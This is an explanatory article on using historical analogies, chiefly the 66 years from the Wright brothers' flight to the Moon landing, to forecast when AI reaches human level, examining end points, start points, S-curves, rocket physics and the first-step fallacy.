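# Historical analogies for how long technologies take to mature, and their use in forecasting AI

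## How an argument from past technology to AI works

One way to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) is to assume that it will mature at a similar pace to an earlier technology. Flight is a common choice. In 1903 the Wright brothers kept a powered aeroplane in the air for less than a minute, and 66 years later astronauts landed on the Moon. Max Roser (2023), in *Technology over the long run*, puts those 66 years on a timeline of technology that begins with the first stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Our ancestors took another 2.4 million years to control fire, and several thousand years separate agriculture, writing and the wheel from one another. The time between the Wrights' flight and the Moon landing is very short on that scale, and many people lived to see both events.

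Roser concludes from this history that the world could look very different within the lifetime of children born today. He argues separately that AI could speed up change, because intelligence is the main driver of innovation. If machines supply some of that intelligence, change that now takes decades might happen in a year or less. For dates, he relies on surveys of AI experts, many of whom see a real chance of human-level AI within the next decades, and does not add 66 years to a starting date.

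Other writers have used the same 66 years to make different points. *Aviation's Astonishing Leap* (2013), from the aviation news outlet AIN, counted 66 years forward from the Moon landing to 2035 and asked whether humanity would have made an equally big leap by then. Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* tells the story through Charles Lindbergh, who dined with Orville Wright in 1927 and whom Neil Armstrong invited to the launch of Apollo 11. It argues that big changes come less often now than they did then. Since the same interval can illustrate both acceleration and slowdown, the conclusions must depend mostly on unstated assumptions.

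### The argument in four premises

Some vocabulary first. The *source case* is the past technology from which someone argues, here flight. The *start point* is the event at which the count of years begins (the Wrights' first powered flight), and the *end point* is the event that is supposed to show the technology to be mature (the Moon landing). The *interval* is the calendar time between them, 66 years. To get from there to a forecast about AI takes four premises:

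1. The source case took T years to get from its start point to its end point.
2. AI now stands at a known place on the same path.
3. The goal for AI corresponds to the end point of the source case.
4. Whatever set the pace of the source case sets the pace of AI now.

It follows that AI will take about T years from its own start point, so if it is already *s* years into that period, about T − *s* years remain.

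The value of T depends on the end point chosen. Someone who considers aviation proven by Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 gets 24 years instead of 66.

The forecast depends just as much on where AI is placed on the path. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and compares deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He dates that engine to roughly 2010. Brooks does not make the calculation, but the same 66 years from the history of flight end in 2022 if counted from 1956 and in 2076 if counted from 2010.

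The argument also depends on how its goal is defined. Here, *human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, such as a single system that could take over the desk work of a translator, an accountant and an engineer. Other authors use different definitions, and the choice can change the forecast a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These descriptions sound nearly alike, but the dates are 69 years apart, longer than the time between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing. The time businesses would need to adopt the machines does not fully explain the gap,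 because the answers were 77 years apart in an earlier edition of the survey, where respondents were asked in both questions to consider only what was feasible and ignore adoption (the wording appears in Our World in Data's *AI timelines*, 2023).

The premise about pace is the hardest to check. A technology is often held back by one scarce input, its *limiting factor*. For early aeroplanes, this was engine power for a given weight. If AI has a quite different limiting factor, or if its shortage eases at a different rate, there is no reason to expect AI to take the same number of years. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also consider it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so speed up the making of better AI systems, which aeroplanes could not do for flight. They therefore assume that AI improves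 without great jumps as computing power and research effort increase, but they assume no limit on how much it improves per calendar year. An analogy that applies an interval in years from a past technology to AI depends on such a limit.

### Three conclusions from the same story

People draw at least three conclusions from the history of flight: that change can be fast, that technologies take decades to mature, and that nobody can know the date in advance. These conclusions need very different amounts of support.

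One example is enough to show that change can be fast. Flight went from barely working to spectacular within a lifetime, which refutes the claim that no technology does so, whether or not AI resembles an aeroplane at all. Roser makes this argument with the 66 years from the first powered flight to the Moon landing, and it is sound. But its conclusion is weak, because it shows only that fast change is possible and leaves open how often it happens.

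To estimate how often something happens, a forecaster needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. One might be all the vehicles that inventors have shown to work since 1800. Flight alone is a poor sample because people remember it precisely for having reached the Moon. *Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the technologies that succeeded. For example, averaging how long the aeroplane, the telephone and the television took to mature leaves out every invention that stalled. Because those inventions have not matured, omitting them makes the average too short.

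One example is enough to show that a technology *can* take decades to mature, but Brooks claims that AI *will*. He points out that no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or even 1920, expects deep learning to be replaced in the same way, and puts human-level AI "out of reach for a long, long time". His forecast depends on all four premises, just as an exact date does, although a vaguer forecast tolerates more error in each. Brooks also admits that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards. The analogy makes his view clear, but the evidence for it still has to come from AI itself.

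The third conclusion rests on people's forecasts of flight and doesn't depend on the length of the interval. Our World in Data recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a prediction from a 1903 article that it would take one million to ten million years to develop a flying machine that would really fly. These stories show that confident people, including experts, can be wrong by a huge margin. Establishing whether they usually are would require the whole record of forecasts, because two famous mistakes are too few.

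This conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the one about decades. Anyone who thinks the date is unknowable cannot also use the history of flight to conclude that human-level AI is decades away. Brooks comes close to holding both views, since he writes that nobody knows how long human-level AI will take but is sure that it will take a long time. His position is consistent if he has grounds for a minimum and none for a maximum. His argument for a minimum is that human-level AI needs the equivalent of rockets and the field has only aeroplanes, so it depends on whether that is true of present methods.

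### Capability, adoption and the S-curve

A technology can mature in capability or in adoption. *Capability* is what the best existing machine can do, however few people use it. For example, according to Our World in Data, the distance record for powered flight rose from 0.28 kilometres in 1903 to almost 41,500 in 2006, a nearly 150,000-fold increase. *Adoption* is the spread of a working technology through the economy. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) reports that the car took 74 years to go from about 10% to 90% of American households, the telephone 66, and colour television 19.

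The telephone and flight figures are both 66 years by coincidence, and they measure different things. The first is the time households took to acquire a device that already worked, and the second is the time engineers took to build machines that nobody had built before. Together they therefore don't show that "technologies take 66 years." Forecasters can easily confuse different milestones for AI too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, in which a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then is used in widespread products, and then measurably affects work or security. They note that a computer scientist who expects human-level systems by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

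Capability and adoption often follow an *S-curve*: growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off. Growth in the early part is roughly exponential, because each gain makes the next one larger, until some limit begins to bite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for it, the logistic:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the number of households with a telephone, *t* is time, *k* sets the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term is negligible and A grows exponentially. As A nears K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

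Because the curve is long and flat at both ends, a small change in the levels at which the count starts and stops makes a large change in the number of years. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 99% of the ceiling takes about 2.1 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. If the telephone had followed such a curve exactly, measuring from 1% to 99% would turn its 66 years into 138, even though people bought telephones at the same rate.

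The ceiling on adoption is known in advance, because no more than 100% of households can own a telephone. The ceiling on AI capability is unknown, and the early part of the curve does little to reveal it. For example, two technologies might both start at 1 and double every year at first, one with a ceiling of a thousand and the other with a ceiling of a million. After five years they would stand at about 31 and 32, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Yet the first would reach half its ceiling, 500, after about ten years, while the second would reach half its ceiling, 500,000, after about twenty.

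Researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially or along an S-curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that an exponential describes the trend better than a straight line. METR rejects the logistic because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data produce very different ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by contrast, an S-shaped model has by far the lowest error of three candidates, and it predicts that the latest wave of growth will begin to slow in the near future. This model also fits better than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison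 is not rigorous. So far, METR's tasks have reached the limit of what they can measure before growth has slowed. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### What an AI timeline forecasts

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, sometimes under stated conditions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That date is conditional on such a system arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. In its *Q2.5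 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dates for the case where development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it.

Besides such surveys, forecasters extend measured trends, such as task length, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). They also estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and project when somebody could afford it. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of this type gave a central date of 2050, according to Our World in Data, and in 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward by ten years. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies are of limited value next to such methods because nothing like human-level AI has happened before. But these methods have weaknesses too. In an earlier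 version of the AI Futures Project's model, a single uncertain parameter could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

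## From the Wright Flyer to Apollo 11

The 66 years between the Wright brothers' first powered flight and the Moon landing cover two technologies, the aeroplane and the rocket, which work on different principles and which engineers developed largely separately. The interval also leaves out the decades after 1969, when airliners stopped getting faster and people stopped going to the Moon.

### From Kitty Hawk to the jet airliner

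On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet (37 metres) in 12 seconds. Five people besides the brothers were present, according to the brothers' 1908 account, reprinted in Wright State University Libraries' *a flight very modest compared with that of birds* (2011). Wilbur made the fourth and longest flight of the day, 852 feet (260 metres) in 59 seconds. According to American Heritage, the aeroplane could not yet turn, its engine ran badly, and it tended to dive into the sand.

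The speed of the first flight depends on how it is measured. The Flyer moved over the ground at 6.8 mph, the figure AIN quotes when comparing the flight with Apollo 11. But Orville was flying into a 27 mph wind, and the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* gives the speed through the air as 34 mph. Speed through the air keeps an aeroplane up, so a comparison that starts from 6.8 mph makes later progress look five times as large as it was.

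Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. The Douglas DC-3, an all-metal airliner with room for about 30 passengers, began regular service in 1936.

By then propellers were close to their limit, because they lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. A jet engine instead produces thrust by compressing air, burning fuel in it and expelling the hot gas backwards. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the idea independently in the 1930s, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in August 1939. In October 1947 Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in the Bell X-1, which was dropped from a bomber and powered by a rocket rather than a jet. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and the Boeing 707 began carrying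 passengers across the Atlantic in 1958.

Official speed records are a rough measure of capability over these decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, from a group that researches the future of AI, finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from then to 1965. The change came with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph in March 1956. At the earlier rate, that 310 mph gain would have taken 19 years. The 129 mph average includes this jump, and after it the record rose by about 103 mph a year.

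Some of the leap comes from the choice of data. AI Impacts used an online list that it did not verify, and it counted only official records, which it understands to cover crewed aircraft that can take off under their own power. That excludes the X-1, which reached 891 mph in November 1947, more than eight years before any official record passed that speed.

The break comes in a different year, 1919, if progress is measured by how fast people crossed the Atlantic. In a companion study, AI Impacts gives Alcock and Brown's speed that year as 106 knots, or 122 mph. At the earlier rate of progress, crossings would have taken another 351 years to get that fast. Yet the speed was unremarkable for an aeroplane, since a French racer had reached 127 mph in 1913. A new technology can improve steadily for years and still cause a sudden change in a particular use when it becomes good enough for that use.

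### The separate history of rockets

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed of a rocket in 1903, the year of the Wrights' flight, but he had no rocket to test it on. The American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fueled rocket in March 1926, and it rose about 41 feet and flew for two and a half seconds. In October 1942 a team working for the German army made the first successful launch of the V-2, a ballistic missile that could climb out of the atmosphere. The Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 and Yuri Gagarin in April 1961. In July 1969 a Saturn V rocket sent Apollo 11 to the Moon.

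Tsiolkovsky's equation explains why this took a different kind of machine. A rocket accelerates by throwing part of its own mass backwards. If it has mass *m* and expels a small amount of propellant at speed vₑ, conservation of momentum gives

m dv = −vₑ dm

where dv is the small gain in speed and dm the small (negative) change in mass. Adding up these gains from ignition until the engine stops gives the rocket equation:

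Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass at ignition, m₁ is its mass when the engine stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, so engineers add to the Δv a flight requires to account for them.

Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s, including those losses. A rocket that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s, so m₀/m₁ must be e^(9.4/3), or about 23. Of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad, 95.6 are propellant, and the remaining 4.4 have to include the tanks, engines and cargo.

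Going on towards the Moon takes roughly another 3.1 km/s. This is only a third more Δv, but the ratio rises to e^(12.5/3), or about 64, and the 4.4 tonnes shrink to 1.6. No one could build tanks and engines that light for 100 tonnes of propellant. The Saturn V therefore dropped each lower stage when it was empty, so that the engines above did not have to push dead weight, and burned hydrogen in its upper stages, which gives a faster exhaust. Even so, it weighed almost 3,000 tonnes at launch and sent fewer than 50 tonnes to the Moon.

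Most of this arithmetic doesn't apply to an aeroplane, because it uses the air. Burning a kilogram of kerosene takes about 3.4 kilograms of oxygen, which a jet engine draws in as it flies and a rocket has to carry. Most of what a jet or a propeller pushes backwards is also air. The wing supports the aircraft, so an airliner can cruise with a thrust of perhaps a fifteenth of its weight, whereas a rocket that takes off vertically needs a thrust greater than its weight. But an aeroplane has to stay in the air, where drag and heating increase with speed. A rocket above the atmosphere avoids both, and is limited instead by the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that can be propellant, neither of which is improved by better wings or propellers.

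The histories of the aeroplane and the rocket shared people and organisations. The aircraft manufacturers Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one of the Saturn V's three stages. Neil Armstrong had been a test pilot, and NASA grew out of the American government's agency for aeronautical research. Aviation supplied skills that the Moon landing needed, such as making light structures and controlling fast vehicles.

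Improving the Wright Flyer would never have produced a Saturn V. Rocketry took 43 years to put people on the Moon, counting from Goddard's first launch, which is the nearest equivalent to the Wrights' first flight. It took 27 years from the V-2 and 12 from Sputnik. Counting from Tsiolkovsky's equation also gives 66 years, but this is a coincidence, because the equation was theory and the Flyer was a working machine. The 66 years from the Flyer to Apollo 11 measure how long people took to get from one goal to a much harder one by whatever method worked, not how long any single technology took to mature.

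### How the end point decides the interval

To measure how long aeroplanes alone took to mature, one can end the count before the Moon landing, at any of several achievements that people at the time could reasonably have seen as proof that aeroplanes were an established technology. The count can also start before 1903. Otto Lilienthal began making controlled glides in Germany in 1891, and the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with a fixed wing for lift, a separate means of propulsion and a tail in 1799. The table gives the interval from each start to each end point. Its last column gives the year AI would reach the corresponding stage if it developed at the same pace and if 2010, Brooks's rough date for the arrival of deep learning, corresponds to 1903.

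| End point | Year | Years from the Wrights (1903) | Years from Lilienthal (1891) | Years from Cayley (1799) | Corresponding year for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First aeroplane across the Channel | 1909 | 6 | 18 | 110 | 2016 |
| First nonstop flight across the Atlantic | 1919 | 16 | 28 | 120 | 2026 |
| DC-3 in airline service | 1936 | 33 | 45 | 137 | 2043 |
| Boeing 707 in service across the Atlantic | 1958 | 55 | 67 | 159 | 2065 |
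| People on the Moon | 1969 | 66 | 78 | 170 | 2076 |

The dates in the last column range from 2016 to 2076 only because they use different end points. Without getting any facts wrong, someone could argue that AI is moving fast by choosing the Atlantic crossing, or slowly by choosing the Moon landing.

Moving the starting date has a similar effect. Brooks begins in 1956 and compares early AI research with gliders, which suggests matching 1956 with a date before the Wright Flyer. If 1956 corresponds to Lilienthal's first glides, the equivalent of the Moon landing comes 78 years later, in 2034, or in 2126 if 1956 corresponds to Cayley's sketch.

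The case for beginning in 1903 depends on a careful definition of the achievement. The National Park Service credits the Wrights with the first crewed, heavier-than-air machine to leave the ground by its own power, move forward under control without losing speed, and land on a point as high as the one it started from. Nearly every part of that description rules out someone else. "Heavier-than-air" excludes balloons; *Human flight was still 7 years away in 1776* (Wall, 2026) includes them and so dates human flight from 1783. "By its own power" excludes Lilienthal's gliders. "Crewed" excludes the steam-powered model that Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, repeatedly flew about 3,000 feet over the Potomac in May 1896, more than three times as far as Wilbur's best flight at Kitty Hawk.

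The Wrights also saw themselves as building on earlier work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's edition of Orville Wright's *How We Made The First Flight* includes a letter that Wilbur sent to the Smithsonian in 1899. Wilbur wrote that he had built toy flying machines in the style of Cayley's as a boy, and he asked for everything the institution had published on flight. He hoped to add a little to existing knowledge to help whoever finally succeeded.

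Historians can start the count in 1903 because they know which line of work led to aeroplanes. A well-informed observer in 1896 might have started it with Langley's model, but Langley's full-size machine failed for the last time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Anyone who picks a start point for AI today is in the same position as that observer, since nobody yet knows which of the existing methods, if any, leads to human-level AI.

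### What happened after 1969

The official airspeed record reached 2,070 mph in 1965. An American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft raised it to 2,193 mph in July 1976, and it has stayed there for the 50 years since. If the record had kept rising from 1965 at the 129 mph a year that AI Impacts measured for the preceding decade, it would now be about 10,000 mph.

The older, slower trend would have given a good forecast for 2026. Adding 16 mph a year to the 1955 record gives about 1,960 mph, within 11% of the actual record. This was partly luck, since the same trend gives less than half the actual record for 1965. Still, a forecaster in the early 1960s would have done better to use the trend of the previous half-century than that of the previous few years, though he could not have known this from the speeds alone.

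Airliner speeds levelled off earlier and more completely. In his 2014 talk *Web Design*, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski lists them by decade: 170 km/h for a Junkers G 24 in the 1920s, 333 for the DC-3, 480 for the Boeing Stratocruiser in the 1940s, and nearly 1,000 for the 707. Over that period speeds doubled about every 13 years. Had that rate continued, airliners in 2014 would have flown at about 20,000 km/h. The Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner of that year, was slightly slower than the 707.

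Passengers today cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as in 1958. Concorde was the one lasting exception. It carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, when its operators retired it without a successor.

Crewed flights to the Moon stopped after December 1972, though forecasters at the time expected human spaceflight to expand. In a 2006 essay for Natural History, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson recalls that in 1967 The Wall Street Journal reported that most experts expected a landing on Mars by 1985, and that RAND Corporation forecasts gave a 60% chance of a crewed lunar base by 1986. The rocket pioneer Robert Truax predicted in 1980 that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, but the actual number that year was three.

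The pause in lunar flight has partly ended. Between 1 and 10 April 2026, Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back without landing, the first people to make the journey in more than half a century (NASA, 2026). The next mission, Artemis III, will stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with commercially built landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the mission is on track for the middle of 2027, and *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (Deal, 2026), a November update, describes continued work towards it.

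NASA hopes to land people on the Moon in 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), it will not choose between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's until tests show which is better. A landing that year would come 56 years after the last Apollo landing, slightly longer than the time between the Wrights' first flight and the 707's first transatlantic service. NASA's new rocket has more thrust than the Saturn V, 8.8 million pounds against about 7.6 million, but can send little more than half as much mass to the Moon.

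### Was the limit physical, economic or political?

Ceglowski uses the history of aviation to argue against extrapolation. He imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 who has seen airliners go from propellers to jets within his working life. Boeing's best engineers are designing a supersonic airliner, the 2707, to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. The 747 is a stopgap, with a hump that makes it easier to load as a freighter once the 2707 replaces it. Pan Am has a waiting list of more than 90,000 people for flights to the Moon. The engineer would predict routine supersonic travel and Moon bases by 2014. He would least expect what happened, which is that airliners still looked and flew like the 707.

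Ceglowski gives three reasons why the engineer would be wrong. Faster aircraft needed exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel, so each gain in speed cost more than the last. They also had side effects that designers had not taken seriously, such as damage to the ozone layer and the sonic boom, which the US Air Force tested on the people of Oklahoma City for six months. Existing aircraft were also good enough, since few travellers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He expects computing to follow the same pattern and predicts that the internet of 2060 will be recognisably the same as that of 2014.

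The cause matters when applying this argument to another technology, because a law of nature, a lack of customers and a change of government policy lead to different forecasts. For airliners, physics made higher speeds expensive but not impossible. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, which is why the 707 and the 787 both cruise just below it. Concorde flew faster than sound for 27 years, and the SR-71 flew at more than three times the speed of sound, but Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

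Most passengers would not pay for that. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the countries whose governments had paid to develop the aircraft. Concorde would not have existed without public money, but political decisions also held supersonic travel back. The US Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed many of the routes on which such an aircraft might have made money.

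Demand for flying kept growing. The computer scientist Lemire (2015), replying to Ceglowski in *We need to go beyond the web*, points out that fares fell by half in real terms over a few decades, while the number of flights roughly doubled from its 1970s level. The industry kept improving on price and safety, which passengers valued more than speed. Whether aviation "stopped" after 1969 therefore depends on whether one measures capability, such as speed, or adoption.

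Politics played a much larger part in ending the Moon landings. The Saturn V worked, and American astronauts landed six times. In his Natural History essay, Tyson attributes both the programme's rise and its end to the Cold War. In November 1962 President Kennedy told NASA's leaders "I'm not that interested in space", and said that only the aim of beating the Soviet Union justified such spending. After the United States won the race, funding fell sharply, NASA cancelled further Saturn V rockets, and the manufacturers' specialised tools were destroyed.

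Isaacman (2026), NASA's current administrator, gives a similar explanation for the long gap that followed. In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he notes that the Moon landing came only nine months after the end of the first crewed Apollo flight, and he blames the later delay on institutional inertia, misplaced priorities and decades of bad decisions. He was arguing for his own reforms, so he had reason to stress causes that management can fix. But the sequence of events partly supports him, because no new physical limit prevented lunar flights in 1973 or had to be overcome before Artemis II could fly.

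Because of the rocket equation, so little of a rocket's launch mass reaches the Moon that each trip was extremely expensive, and only a government with a strong motive would pay for it. Airliners and Moon rockets both stopped advancing because physics made the next step expensive and the people who would have had to pay for it decided it was not worth the money. Such a decision can be reversed when motives change, as the new competition with China to land on the Moon shows, but supersonic passenger travel has yet to find enough paying customers.

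Ceglowski's argument is convincing as a warning. In 1965 there was a rapid trend, prototypes of the next generation and enthusiastic experts, and the forecast still failed. The argument is less convincing as a prediction about computing because, like the argument from the 66 years, it relies on one example. An engineer who made the same extrapolation in 1935 or 1945 would have been broadly right, since airliners kept getting faster until 1958. To argue that AI will level off too, one would need evidence that further capability is becoming too expensive for what it is worth to buyers or governments. A passenger gains little from saving three more hours on a journey that already takes less than a day. The history of aircraft cannot show whether users of AI will come to feel the same about more capable systems, because that depends on the demand for intellectual work.

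## Matching stages of flight to stages of AI

Anyone who uses the 66 years from the Wright Flyer to the Moon landing to forecast AI has to decide which event in AI corresponds to the Flyer and whether human-level AI corresponds to the landing. Well-informed people disagree about both.

### Which AI system was the Wright Flyer?

There are at least four reasonable candidates. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a nerve cell, which adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Today's neural networks descend from it. In 1956 a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launched AI as a field of research. Brey (2001) points out in *Hubert Dreyfus* that this was only ten years after the first programmable digital computer.

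In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), such networks had existed since the 1970s but became powerful only with huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The latest candidate is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022.

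The table counts forward from each date by 33 years, the time from the Flyer to the DC-3 airliner, and by 66 years, the time from the Flyer to the Moon landing.

| Event taken as AI's Wright Flyer | Year | 33 years later (DC-3) | 66 years later (Moon landing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron | 1943 | 1976 | 2009 |
| Dartmouth workshop | 1956 | 1989 | 2022 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2045 | 2078 |
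| ChatGPT | 2022 | 2055 | 2088 |

In either column, the choice of start date moves the forecast by 79 years, which is longer than the time from the Flyer to the Moon landing. Replacing the Moon landing with the DC-3 moves it by only 33 years.

The Dartmouth row matches the workshop to the Wright Flyer. OpenAI happened to release ChatGPT 66 years after the workshop, the same interval that separated the Wright Flyer from the Moon landing, so under this matching ChatGPT could be called AI's Moon landing. The last row of the table matches ChatGPT to the Wright Flyer instead, which puts AI's Moon landing 62 years from now.

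A forecaster might also drop the first two rows, since nobody had built human-level AI by 2009 or 2022, but that would discard the cases in which the analogy has already failed. The remaining dates, 2078 and 2088, agree fairly well, though it is too early to check them.

A better way to choose is to ask what made the Flyer special. It did, briefly and badly, what later aeroplanes did well. McCulloch and Pitts's neuron was theory, so it has more in common with Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation than with the Flyer, and Dartmouth was a meeting. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon did have a working program at about that time, the Logic Theorist. According to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), it proved 38 of 52 theorems chosen from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. But it was built for proofs in logic,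 just as AlexNet was built for labelling photographs.

ChatGPT could attempt almost any task that someone could put in writing, though often badly. If the goal is a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work, ChatGPT resembles the Wright Flyer more than the other three do. But its release in November 2022 mainly marks a jump in adoption. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been writing passable text on almost any subject since 2020, with far fewer users.

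### Human-level AI as the Moon

Brooks compares deep learning to the first aeroplane engine and human-level AI to reaching the Moon. He seems to have written his essay in about 2020, because he says that 117 years had passed since the first crewed aeroplane flights. He argues that no amount of improvement to the basic design of current AI over the next hundred years will produce human-level AI, because engineers need to invent the equivalent of rockets.

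Brooks is still very optimistic about AI short of human level. He expects current AI to have enormous economic and political effects, as aeroplanes did on war, mail and travel. He also expects people to remain involved in AI applications for many decades, just as most aircraft still have a human pilot on board. But in surveys of experts, he usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times as long as the second most pessimistic person predicts.

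Brooks held this belief before he looked for an analogy, and the history of technology is large enough to supply one for almost any belief about AI. His analogy therefore adds little support for the belief.

His essay also explains why he won't name a date. He compares the unknown difficulty of human-level AI to a gravity well, the pull a rocket has to overcome to leave a planet. If two planets are equally dense, the one twice as wide has twice the surface gravity. Brooks thinks today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit from a planet twice as wide as the Earth, and might never be able to from one four times as wide.

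The problem grows quickly with the planet's size. A low orbit requires a speed of √(gR), where g is the gravity at the surface and R is the planet's radius. Since g is proportional to R, so is the speed. If the losses to gravity and air resistance grow at the same rate, doubling the planet's diameter doubles the required Δv. By the rocket equation, that squares the ratio of the rocket's mass at launch to its mass in orbit. For a rocket that burns kerosene, the ratio is about 23 on Earth, 530 on a planet twice as wide and 280,000 on one four times as wide. Of every 100 tonnes at launch, 4.4 tonnes would reach orbit from Earth and 360 grams from the largest planet.

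Brooks points out that two hundred years ago no one could have given a convincing argument about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because no one knew how the energy in chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. He thinks AI researchers are equally ignorant today, because they don't know what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like and so cannot estimate how hard it will be to build.

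However, this argument supports uncertainty in both directions. From a planet half as wide as the Earth, the same kerosene rocket could put 21 of every 100 tonnes into orbit, and it would not need multiple stages. If nobody knows how deep the gravity well is for AI, it might be shallow. A long wait follows only from his other claim, that current methods cannot reach the goal.

### The first-step fallacy

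That claim is much older than deep learning. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI repeatedly achieved dramatic early success and then ran into unexpected difficulties. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a reduced, six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could see was that machines could play on a full-sized board, though still poorly. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, but in 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice.

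Machine translation followed the same course. It began well because a computer can easily look up words in a dictionary. American government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, concluded that researchers had solved many problems but only the simplest, and that the few remaining ones were very hard.

Bar-Hillel also named the mistake the *first-step fallacy*. Mitchell reports that Dreyfus defined it as the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell finds the same belief in later announcements that systems such as the chess computer Deep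 Blue and GPT-3 were steps towards general AI.

*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the tree with Mount Everest. A climber at the summit is closer to the Moon by about 9 kilometres out of 384,000. That progress is real, but no amount of further climbing will reach the Moon. A rising score on an AI benchmark could be misleading in the same way.

Whether it is misleading depends on the case, and two of Dreyfus's own examples turned out differently. In chess, the early programs were a first step. They searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions. Deep Blue did much the same thing with far more computing power when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examining around 200 million positions a second. The win came 30 years later than Simon had predicted, but he was right that the method could be extended.

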